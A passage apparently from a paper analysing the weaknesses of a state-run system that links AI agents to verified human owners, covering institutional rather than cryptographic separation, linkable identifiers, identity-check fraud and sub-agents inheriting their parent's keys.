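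The separation between the two agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. Both belong to the same state, which can compel both, and no technical control stops an improper request. The system does not notify the person traced. Each agency can log its own half of a trace, but an overseer who combined the logs would learn what the design keeps separate. The paper acknowledges that requiring several parties to supply cryptographic keys would resist abuse better, but says the state would probably appoint those parties too.

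Privacy from businesses is also incomplete, because an agent has the same public identifier at every service, so services can compare their records of what it did. The SIC can see which agents belong to the same person, even without the person's name. Tracing can also lead to the wrong person, because someone paid to pass the face check once can then register any number of agents for a criminal.

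The system also cannot always identify which of a user's agents acted. Agents reach it through a connector, a program on the user's own machine, and a sub-agent that uses its parent's connector inherits the parent's key pair. As with a helper that signs with Skyway's key, a court could trace a wrong booking to the user but not to the agent that made it.

This hardly matters for a claim against the user, because the same person is behind both agents. It matters more to an operator that wants to fix the fault, or to a service that wants to block the helper but keep dealing with its parent. Giving the helper a separate connector would solve the problem, but the user would have to register it as a new agent, which is a lot of work for a program that may run for only ten seconds.
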